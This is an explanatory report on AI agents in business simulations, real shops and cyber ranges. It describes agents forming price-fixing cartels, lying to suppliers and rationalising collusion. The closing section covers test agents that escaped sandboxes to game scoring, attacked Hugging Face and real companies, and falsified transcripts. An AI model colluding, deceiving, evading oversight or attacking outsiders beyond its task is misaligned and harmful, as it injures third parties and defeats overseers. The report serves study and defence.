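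TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US anti-cartel law, but it later proposed price floors anyway. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

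Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and reasoned that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In other cases, it described a plan as collusion and went ahead with it.

In a September 2026 review of several security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had rationalised engaging in price-fixing after describing it as unethical. Anthropic cited this as a milder case of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The same fault had much more serious effects when models misjudged whether their surroundings were real.

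These passages show that the model could identify price-fixing as wrong, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation for the collusion. They don't prove that the excuse caused the collusion, because a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of why it acts.

Andon Labs ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, did so in 4 of 12. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude, because a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was more than double Opus 4.8's.

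Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an action than on how harmful it is. A simpler possibility is that Fable 5's training covered insurance fraud more thoroughly than bluffing and informal price agreements. Its refusal of one crime isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

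Not every later model behaves worse. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every game, but two months later Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It still lied to suppliers, so whatever reduced its collusion didn't make it honest in general.

### Claude as a real shopkeeper

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the experiment, called Project Vend, as the next step after Vending-Bench, to see how the simulated research carried over to the physical world.

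Claudius's instructions were similar to those in the simulation. According to the prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, was to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, such as Dutch specialities that an employee wanted. But staff persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes, a heavy novelty item, and it sold them well below cost. It also made up a Venmo account for payments, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. On 1 April it insisted that it was a person who could deliver products while wearing a blazer, and it sent many alarmed messages to the building's security staff.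 Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", though it thought most of the failures had clear remedies.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. AllMind's *Project Vend* lists other changes, including a customer database, a better view of the stock, and two more agents. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, and Clothius made branded merchandise. The business expanded to three locations. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added the chief executive agent, according to CalcSnippets, and the shop became profitable.

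Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The Decoder credits better software and more bureaucracy, but reports that the agents still made legal errors and could still be manipulated. The business also remained small. At one point it had taken in $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

Agents did badly in other real shops around the same time. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the agents running its machines had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent offered customers credit that they could spend at its cheaper happy-hour prices, in effect borrowing money on terrible terms. Futurism reports that a kiosk at *The Wall Street Journal* went broke after the agent acquired a PlayStation, wine and a live fish.

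Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. According to Distill Intelligence, the café's agent, Mona, made 44,000 kronor in sales and closed business deals, but accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity.

In the newest real-world test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent a business and run it. It shows fifteen businesses, five each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including a seller of same-day funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales, and all had lost money, about $2,700 in total. New businesses usually lose money at first, so this is weak evidence of how they will do in the long run. Still, a high score with a ready-made vending machine doesn't mean that an agent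 can find customers for its own idea.

### What the simulation predicted and missed

| | Simulation | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The best agents find good suppliers and bargain well | Claudius quickly found sellers of unusual goods |
| Planning | Early agents often deteriorated, while the best recent ones stay consistent all year | Agents in 2025 struggled with long-term planning |
| Customers | They respond to price, weather and season, and some demand refunds | They talked agents into discounts and bad purchases |
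| Common fault | Treating customers too harshly | Treating customers too generously |
| Identity | The prompt supplies a name, an email address and a home office | Claudius claimed to be a person in a blazer |
| Cost of a mistake | A lower score | Lost money and wasted staff time |

As in the simulation, Claudius could do the routine parts of the job, such as finding products and using its tools. It had trouble with judgment over many weeks, as agents had in the original test.

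The simulation did not capture how real customers behave. A simulated customer can demand a refund, but the office staff joked with Claudius, invented reasons for discounts and compared notes on what worked. A better simulation could include customers like these, and Andon Labs did add dishonest suppliers after its experience with real machines. But testers can only add tricks that somebody has already thought of, and real customers will probably think of more.

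The identity problem would also have been hard to foresee. A simulated agent can keep acting as if it has a home office because nobody will visit, but an agent in a real office eventually promises to deliver something in person and leaves somebody waiting for a delivery it can't make.

Because the business was real, Claudius's actions could also harm or inconvenience other people. A customer who paid into a made-up account could have lost the money, and the security staff had to deal with Claudius's messages. A final bank balance, even an accurate one, would not show these effects.

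The most striking difference is that the simulated shopkeepers refused customers refunds, while the real ones practically gave goods away. The models were also different, so this doesn't show that agents are ruthless in simulations and kind in real life. Most of the detailed reports from real shops concern models from 2025, and the reports of cartels and withheld refunds begin with Opus 4.6 in 2026. Developers may have trained the later models to be less eager to please, and made them somewhat less honest in the process.

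### Does it matter that the shop is a game?

The objection that lies in Diplomacy are just part of the game also applies here, because a model that detects that its customers are simulated might treat cheating them as harmless.

Some of the models' own reasoning supports this. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, but apparently because it expected the simulation to punish misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* contrasts it with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which turned down collusion, saying that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If Opus 4.8 was honest because it expected a penalty in the game, it might not be honest in a real shop with lax supervision.

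However, the belief that a shop is simulated can't explain all the differences between models. GPT-6 Sol lied and GPT-6 Astra didn't, although both ran the same kind of simulated business.

Telling a model about a test can also improve its conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one coding task, and it concerns the belief that somebody is grading the model's honesty, which gives it a reason to behave, rather than the belief that nobody can get hurt, which gives it a reason to relax. An agent in Vending-Bench could hold either belief or both.

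Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers the objection differently. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models reliably can. This seems right, and the incidents Anthropic reviewed in September strongly support it, because some of its models attacked real systems while maintaining that they were in a simulation.

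Petersson's argument doesn't show how often an agent would cheat in an ordinary shop, though. ZenML's summary lists collusion and lying among the problems that Andon Labs' deployments revealed, but this evidence is much less specific than the emails from the simulation. The best test would be to give the same current model the same instructions in a simulated shop and a real one, and compare what it tells its suppliers.

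Other simulated tests can also give a different impression of the same model. Five days before Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, Anthropic had reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be true, because Anthropic used its standard audits, while the Arena gave the model rivals, a year of financial pressure and a management that ignored complaints. The Arena results suggest how a model tends to behave under those conditions, most of which a business would recreate if it set aggressive targets and didn't read its agent's emails.

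### From running a shop to running a fraud

A shopkeeper has to know what competitors charge, bargain with strangers, keep track of promises and notice when a deal has gone bad. An agent that can do these things can also run a cartel. It can watch competitors' prices to check that the other members haven't undercut the agreement, and it can negotiate a shared price floor with rivals much as it negotiates a bulk discount with a supplier.

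Fraud also requires many of the same skills as honest trade. When Opus 5.5 multiplied its real costs by 0.79 to produce believable old prices, it did the same arithmetic as a careful buyer preparing an offer. The only dishonest step was describing the result as what another supplier had charged. A criminal could use the same skill to write convincing invoices for goods that don't exist and have an agent send them to thousands of companies.

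Some of this harm could happen without anyone intending a crime. An owner who tells an agent to maximise profit, meaning within the law, could unknowingly become part of a cartel. The agent's behaviour would be misaligned and would harm shoppers. The collusion would also be hard to trace if the only evidence was a few emails between two companies' agents.

Financial trouble may make this worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running simulated small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. The researchers found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that agents often tried to recover by harmful means, such as activity on the dark web. They also tested how readily web-browsing agents complete transactions when the page hides the illegal context. The experiments were simulated, so the doubts about Vending-Bench also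 apply.

Executives at two large companies can already fix prices themselves, so an agent adds little risk there. Three hundred small online sellers could never have negotiated and policed such an agreement by hand, but their agents might be able to. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent betrayal suggests that these cartels could be unstable, which would give shoppers some protection. But agents that get better at long-term planning may also get better at recognizing when an agreement is worth keeping.

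Honest traders gain from the same improvements. A corner shop that can't afford a purchasing department could use an agent to find cheaper suppliers, and a supplier could use one to check whether a buyer's claim about a rival's quote is plausible. Owners can take some decisions away from the agent. Ordinary software can pay every valid refund automatically and block email to competitors. Lies to suppliers are harder to prevent this way, because the agent has to write to suppliers to run the shop.

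## Simulated company networks as a test of attack and defence

An agent that attacks a simulated company network uses the same programs as it would against a real one, and a copied server behaves almost exactly like the original. The simulation is therefore closer to reality than it was for racing drones, whose simulators modelled air badly, or for Claudius, which dealt with customers nobody had thought to simulate. The remaining differences are mostly in who else is on the network and how well its owners maintain it.

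### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest test of hacking skill is a capture-the-flag task, or CTF. A tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness, and the player has to find and exploit the weakness to reach the flag. A program can check the answer. Most CTFs test one skill at a time.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

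A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers, usually with servers, staff accounts and shared files. An attacker looks for a way in, takes over one machine, searches it for information that gives access to others, and spreads until it controls the network. A range tests more than a CTF because the agent has to connect these stages itself. It must decide which machines matter, remember what it found hours earlier and give up on dead ends.

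Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, differed much more on a simulated network than on separate security tasks. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on tasks in attacking networks and Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. On AISI's hardest range, Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded.

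This roughly matches the *pⁿ* formula. An agent that gets each step right 94% of the time completes 32 steps in a row only 14% of the time. The 14% figure is only an illustration, because Irregular's tasks aren't the steps of one attack.

In CTF tasks, players also know where to look. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without that help, on 110 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. The agents started with only a web address or the address of one machine. The best of the six systems, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. More concrete hints raised these rates to 33.0% and 46.3%, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the weak spot.

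### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway.

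A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the later Mythos was better on this range, because a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time if the two were equally good.

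The same update gave stronger evidence of progress on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview had never completed it. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the equipment. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

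These scores also depend on how long the testers let the model run. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), when performance was still rising. An attacker who paid for more tokens could probably do better with the same model.

AISI's forecasts have quickly gone out of date. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the security tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the new trend. At the time, AISI couldn't tell whether progress had sped up or made a single jump. Results from its next range make a single jump seem unlikely.

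### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contains a deliberately planted route to full control, so an agent can succeed by working out what a puzzle-maker would have hidden. That approach does not help against a real company. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a range without this weakness. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, reviewed the design.

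The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no planted route in. To succeed, a model has to find a way through that the designers didn't intend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the times and costs:

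| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

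The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same record. The difference between 78% and 100% matters little to an attacker, though, since a second attempt costs another $168.

The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones didn't work. This went beyond running known tools in the right order, and AISI hadn't seen it in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI also considers the results consistent with the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models for cyber capability.

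The price matters as much as the success rate. A skilled security tester costs more than $168 for a day's work, and many small organisations never hire one. At $168 per test, a hospital could test its own network every week for under $9,000 a year, but a criminal with the same model could attack 52 hospitals for the same money.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they can do rather than what they agree to do. A member of the public who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company would face refusals and filters. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly points out that the result doesn't show that anyone could use the public version this way. The result is more relevant to cases where someone steals the model or gets round its safeguards, or where a developer releases an equally capable model without any.

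A setup error also gave the models access inside the Zero Energy network that AISI hadn't intended. This makes the result weaker evidence that the models could get into a hardened company's network from outside. The error probably doesn't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed, if Sol had the same access.

Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, finding that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result, since AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. Irregular's targets may have been better protected, or the unintended access may explain the difference. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so a company can't tell from either result whether its own network would withstand an attack.

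Nobody was defending the network, which is the most important omission. Large companies use software to detect intruders and have staff who respond to alarms. In AISI's ranges, an agent could set off any number of alarms without penalty, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours.

Defenders would probably make a large difference, because agents seem to be much worse at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the new model hardly improved at evasion while it improved at other tasks. In the ranges that Liu, Dai and colleagues built, agents walked into honeypots, decoy machines that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. In a hypothetical network with five independent checks, an intruder with a 52% chance of evading each one would evade all five only about 4% of the time. However, a real attacker may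 finish before anyone reacts to the alarm, and the gap between hiding and breaking in may not last, because developers could train agents to be stealthier.

Agents can also look up the answers to public ranges. In one test on a commercial training network, an agent collected 19 of 27 flags, but it had found published solutions online, and the researchers accepted only 14 of the flags. AISI avoids this problem by using Zero Energy, which had no published solution.

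### Adding a defending agent

After catching that agent cheating, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* what happens when another agent defends the network. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller one that a company can run on its own computers. The defender read the network's logs and could block connections, stop suspicious programs, change passwords or cut off a machine.

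The headline result is that attackers' success fell from 41–100% without defenders to 0–55% with them. However, the two ranges don't cover the same networks. The 41% is the share of flags that the attacker captured across eight networks in an open-source range, and the researchers added defenders to only two of the eight. On those two networks, the attacker captured the following numbers of flags in an hour:

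| Defence | Small network (6 machines) | Large network (30 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine achieved little, because the attacker used a similar machine next to it and still got 60–70% of the flags. The headline figure of 55% therefore describes only the better defences that the researchers tried.

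A defender with access to the whole network stopped the attacker completely, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41 per session. But on the large network it did so partly by making every server unreachable. The score counted captured flags but did not measure whether the servers still provided their services, so a defender could get full marks for a response that would shut down a business. In one run, the defending agent locked itself out of the machine it was guarding.

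Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then tried two exercises that a commercial provider designed for professional and military training. On a simulated intelligence network, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a simulated technology company, a defender running on Opus 4.6 cut the attacker's pace by two-thirds and the number of machines it took by 45%. With alias2-mini as the defender, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. The small model noticed the intruder ten times faster than Opus, but it failed to change passwords and locked itself out.

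The defenders had administrator passwords, a map of the network and, in the professional exercises, a 30-minute head start. Most of this seems fair, since a real company knows its own network and has far longer than 30 minutes to prepare. But the defenders did not have to keep email, payments and everything else working while they protected the network, as they usually would in a real company.

The small model, alias2-mini, captured no flags on any of the eight networks as an attacker, but as a defender on two of them it did as well as Opus 4.6. Securing known machines is apparently easier than finding a way through unknown ones, so some models may be useful to defenders while being almost useless to attackers. Anyone could share such a model with little risk. The finding needs confirmation from independent researchers, because most of the team works at Alias Robotics, the company behind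 alias2-mini. The advantage also has limits, since the model failed in the harder exercise.

### Finding flaws in order to fix them

Defenders can also use agents before any attack begins, to search for flaws and write patches, which are updates that repair them.

DARPA, the agency behind the AI dogfights, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched large open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, and the systems together found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

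The competition required entrants to patch flaws as well as find them, which makes it a better test of defence than most. A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking the program, and somebody must write tests to check both. The finalists also agreed to release their systems as open-source software, which helps small software projects that can't afford a security team but also helps people looking for flaws to exploit.

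By 2026, companies were finding many flaws this way. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies first, partly so they could search their own software. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Logan Graham said these companies found "many thousands" of flaws estimated to be high or critical in severity within a few weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. The severity estimates were made before anyone had checked every case, and a flaw that looks serious in the code may be impossible to reach in practice.

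The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in October 2026 alone, according to a speech by the NCSC's chief executive (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The Linux maintainers count almost any bug that might affect security as a vulnerability, so not all of the thousand were necessarily exploitable. The increase is still a sign that AI is speeding up repair as well as discovery.

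The British government has also begun testing its own networks with frontier models. One project, DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot and expanded to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. In a separate test that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, a team of agents called ARTEMIS examined a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of the ten human testers. Because this network was real, the result is some of the best evidence that the skills agents show in simulated networks carry over to real ones.

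A patch protects only the people who install it. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to prepare for a surge in updates that would deal with decades of neglected maintenance. Many will struggle. A hospital may have to take a scanner out of use to update it, and the manufacturer of an old machine may no longer exist.

Attackers can also learn from a published patch that there was a flaw and roughly where it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow customers take 60 days to install an update and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Those customers are then exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. Attacks this fast are becoming more realistic. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours of somebody publishing a demonstration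 of it.

### Who gains more

Dave Chismon, an NCSC official responsible for the design of secure systems, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. His NCSC essay, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a remark by the security researcher Halvar Flake that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems".

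Martin (2026) sets out Chismon's argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker can easily tell when an attack has worked, and automated tools handle that kind of signal well. A defender often can't tell whether a measure worked, since a quiet week may mean that the defence held or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes also tend to be more harmful when the defending agent makes them. An attacking agent's mistake usually just makes the attack fail, but a defending agent's mistake can block the staff's remote access or take down the payment system, which is damage an attacker might have wanted to cause. Someone then has to answer for it. Chismon notes that a company's board may see little difference between this kind of disruption and one caused by an attacker, except that it can't reprimand the attacker.

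The defending agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* won, but they stopped attackers by making servers unreachable, which few managers would allow an agent to do on its own. A company that requires a person to approve such actions loses some of the speed that made the agent useful.

Chismon's objection applies much more to agents that respond to intruders on live systems than to agents that look for weaknesses in advance. Defenders can run an attacking agent against a copy of their own network, find the route it takes and close it before a real attack. Mistakes on the copy do no damage, so a failed test sets the defender back no more than it would an attacker. The result is just as clear to both, because the agent either got in or it didn't.

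Defenders also have information that attackers lack. The Decoder reports that XBOW, which makes automated hacking tools, tested how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when it could also read the software's source code. A company can always give an agent the source code of its in-house programs, along with passwords and a running copy of the system. An outsider often has to work without these, although anyone can read open-source software.

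This view also has some historical support. Programs that automated parts of hacking became widely available in the 2000s and caused similar alarm. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, both attackers and defenders adopted them as standard tools, and defenders used them to test their own security. The commentary adds that disruption tends to be greatest before defenders adapt. But the older tools needed a skilled person to run them, and agents increasingly don't, so the comparison may be too reassuring.

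Direct comparisons between attacking and defending agents haven't shown a clear winner. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier competition in which agents attacked and defended at the same time, with no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. But its systems were much simpler than a real company's network.

The NCSC takes both positions. Its annual review, published in November, says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network, can monitor it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on it, but adds that this depends on investment and clear direction. This is compatible with Chismon's argument, which is about what defenders can safely do now rather than what they could do later. The government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defending agents, but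 Chismon says that the problem of making their actions safe enough to run unattended is still unsolved.

The disagreement is therefore largely about speed and about which defenders are being considered. Large software companies can search their own code with the best models and ship repairs within days. A small firm that runs ten-year-old software and has no security staff gains much less, and its attackers gain the most. An average over both would hide this difference, which matters because attackers choose their targets.

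### Attacks in 2026

For much of the year, the evidence favoured the defenders. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. It was reasonable then to conclude that the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated.

That changed in the autumn. On 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several industries had reported incidents. The attackers used software frameworks that let a language model run hacking tools. Developers had made these frameworks for companies to test their own security. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals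 and state-backed groups use it. Some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruders access they could use later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

Three weeks earlier, officials launching the NCSC's annual review had said there was still no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC's November post on the attacks, reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers seem to have used AI mainly to exploit old problems such as forgotten passwords and unprotected services, rather than the flaws that frontier models had recently uncovered.

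This fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI tools would lead to more attacks by 2027 on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes. One exception is a campaign that used an AI-developed attack on a previously unknown flaw, which Google disrupted, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” of Threats*. A single campaign isn't enough to show a trend.

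The size of the rise is uncertain because the NCSC gave no figures, and some of it could come from investigators getting better at recognising AI. The rise is at least as likely to be understated. Sophos could show one group's use of AI only because the attackers left their development tools on a device its staff could examine, and it thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is higher than any security company can prove.

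Other statistics are suggestive but don't isolate the effect of AI. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% the year before. AI could have contributed to the increase, but so could serious flaws in a few widely used products.

Anthropic has better evidence about individual attackers from its study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they set up many automated steps to work together, and no longer for their technical skill. The dataset includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so the most careful users are probably missing. Still, it supports the idea that agents reduce the need for expertise, which is where they tend to add the most risk.

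The NCSC's description of the frameworks supports the same conclusion. The agents ran hacking tools that attackers could already get, but they worked faster and more cheaply than people, searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from failures. The marginal risk comes from volume, since a weakness that went unnoticed for years because nobody looked can now be found in minutes. The agents were also noisy and easy to detect, as the evasion scores and the honeypots had suggested.

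Many of these attackers used cheap open models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The attacks therefore resemble The Last Ones much more than Zero Energy, with moderately capable agents succeeding against weakly defended networks. AISI had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could do this once it had access to such a network. Within months, attackers were doing it with the models available to them.

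The NCSC advises organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs. It says these basics would have prevented nearly everything it has seen so far. But Zero Energy followed many of the same practices, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in every run. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the same day as the AISI results, the NCSC tells all organisations to reconsider the risk. The basics may no longer be enough once attackers can get agents as capable as Astra without the safeguards, unless companies have by then used similar agents to find their own weaknesses.

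## When test environments were connected to the real internet

Testers can let an agent freely attack a simulated network only if the agent can't reach anything outside it. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google confirmed that agents had acted against real companies or people during cybersecurity tests. Most of these agents were still trying to pass the test, and no criminal was directing them.

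### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a software flaw and asks it to use the flaw to capture a flag. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, though they could install software through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, and these flaws let them exchange messages and reach the internet.

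Researchers working for METR then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

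Unsolvable tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their messages. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check their method.

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it said the models had been trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the attack did not raise their scores.

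Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Some refused to take part, and another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI also wasn't running its usual monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. It later found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

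The finer details are less certain than the main events. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. There was also so much material that the investigators had AI agents read most of it, and those agents were often unreliable.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported three incidents among 141,006 runs. The company found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

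All four happened in tests built by Irregular, the company that also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. Claude was prompted to find a flag in a fictional setting and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The prompts also didn't list the systems that were off limits.

| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried to quit and then searched elsewhere | Took credentials, changed a system's settings and read one person's personal information |
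| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and deleted a user account |
| Internal research model | The test shut down its target after 24 hours, so it looked for others | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install | Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database |

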